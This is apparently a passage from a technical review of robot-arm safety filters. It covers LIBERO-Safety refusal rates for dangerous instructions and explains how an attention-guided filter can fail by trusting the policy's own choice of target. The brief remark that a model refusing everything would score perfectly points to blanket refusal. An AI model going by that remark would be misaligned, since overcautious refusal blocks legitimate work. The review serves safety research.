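All these filters enforce a minimum distance between the gripper and an object. An instruction to put a metal bowl in a microwave and switch the microwave on is dangerous even if the arm hits nothing on the way. Changing the arm's path would not make the outcome safe, so the robot has to refuse.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes dangerous instructions in a benchmark for policies and the models that reason about their tasks. The researchers showed two of these reasoning models a picture with a dangerous instruction and measured how often each model refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard the model had to foresee, and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same three types. These rates cover only dangerous instructions, so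 a model that refused everything would score 100%.

The benchmark also tests physical safety, where collisions were often not the main reason for failure. On one set of tasks with obstacles on the table, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of runs and collided in only 2.7%. In many of the other runs, it moved hesitantly until time ran out or got the arm into an awkward position. Sometimes it made a clean, stable grasp of the wrong object, usually one that looked like the right one. A collision filter is not designed to prevent such a grasp, and the attention-guided filter would actively permit it.

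### If the filter gets the target wrong

Much of such a filter still does not depend on the task. It calculates how fast the gripper may approach an ellipsoid in the same way for a mug and a plate, and the robot's dynamics and the measurement of shapes are also the same. Only the choice of which objects to protect depends on the instruction. Engineers can therefore test the geometry once for all tasks, but must test the choice of objects on the instructions and scenes that the robot will encounter.

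Some mistakes about which object is the target are more dangerous than others. If the filter mistakes the mug that the robot should pick up for an obstacle, the robot fails at its task but breaks nothing. If it mistakes a wineglass for the target, it stops protecting the wineglass, which the robot may be about to hit. Park and colleagues' rule guards against this second error by protecting every object when the attention weights are close, but it doesn't apply when the wrong object has a clearly higher weight.

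A misread instruction can make AEGIS and the attention-guided filter fail in different ways. AEGIS interprets the instruction with a separate model, so it can still be right when the policy misreads it. However, it protects only the one object it identifies as an obstacle, and Hu and colleagues list misidentified obstacles among the main causes of the remaining collisions. The attention-guided filter protects every object it tracks except the target, but it infers the target from what the policy is about to do, not from what the user asked for. If the policy reaches for the wineglass instead of the mug, the attention head will probably point to the wineglass too, and the filter will let the gripper touch it.

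Park and colleagues' data suggest that the filter has less reliable information about which object to leave unprotected when a run is going wrong, which is when the robot most needs protection. They recorded the attention head in 80 runs of long tasks without using it for control. In 89% of pairs of one successful and one failed run, attention to the correct target early in the run was higher in the successful one. They propose using low early attention as a warning that the policy may fail.
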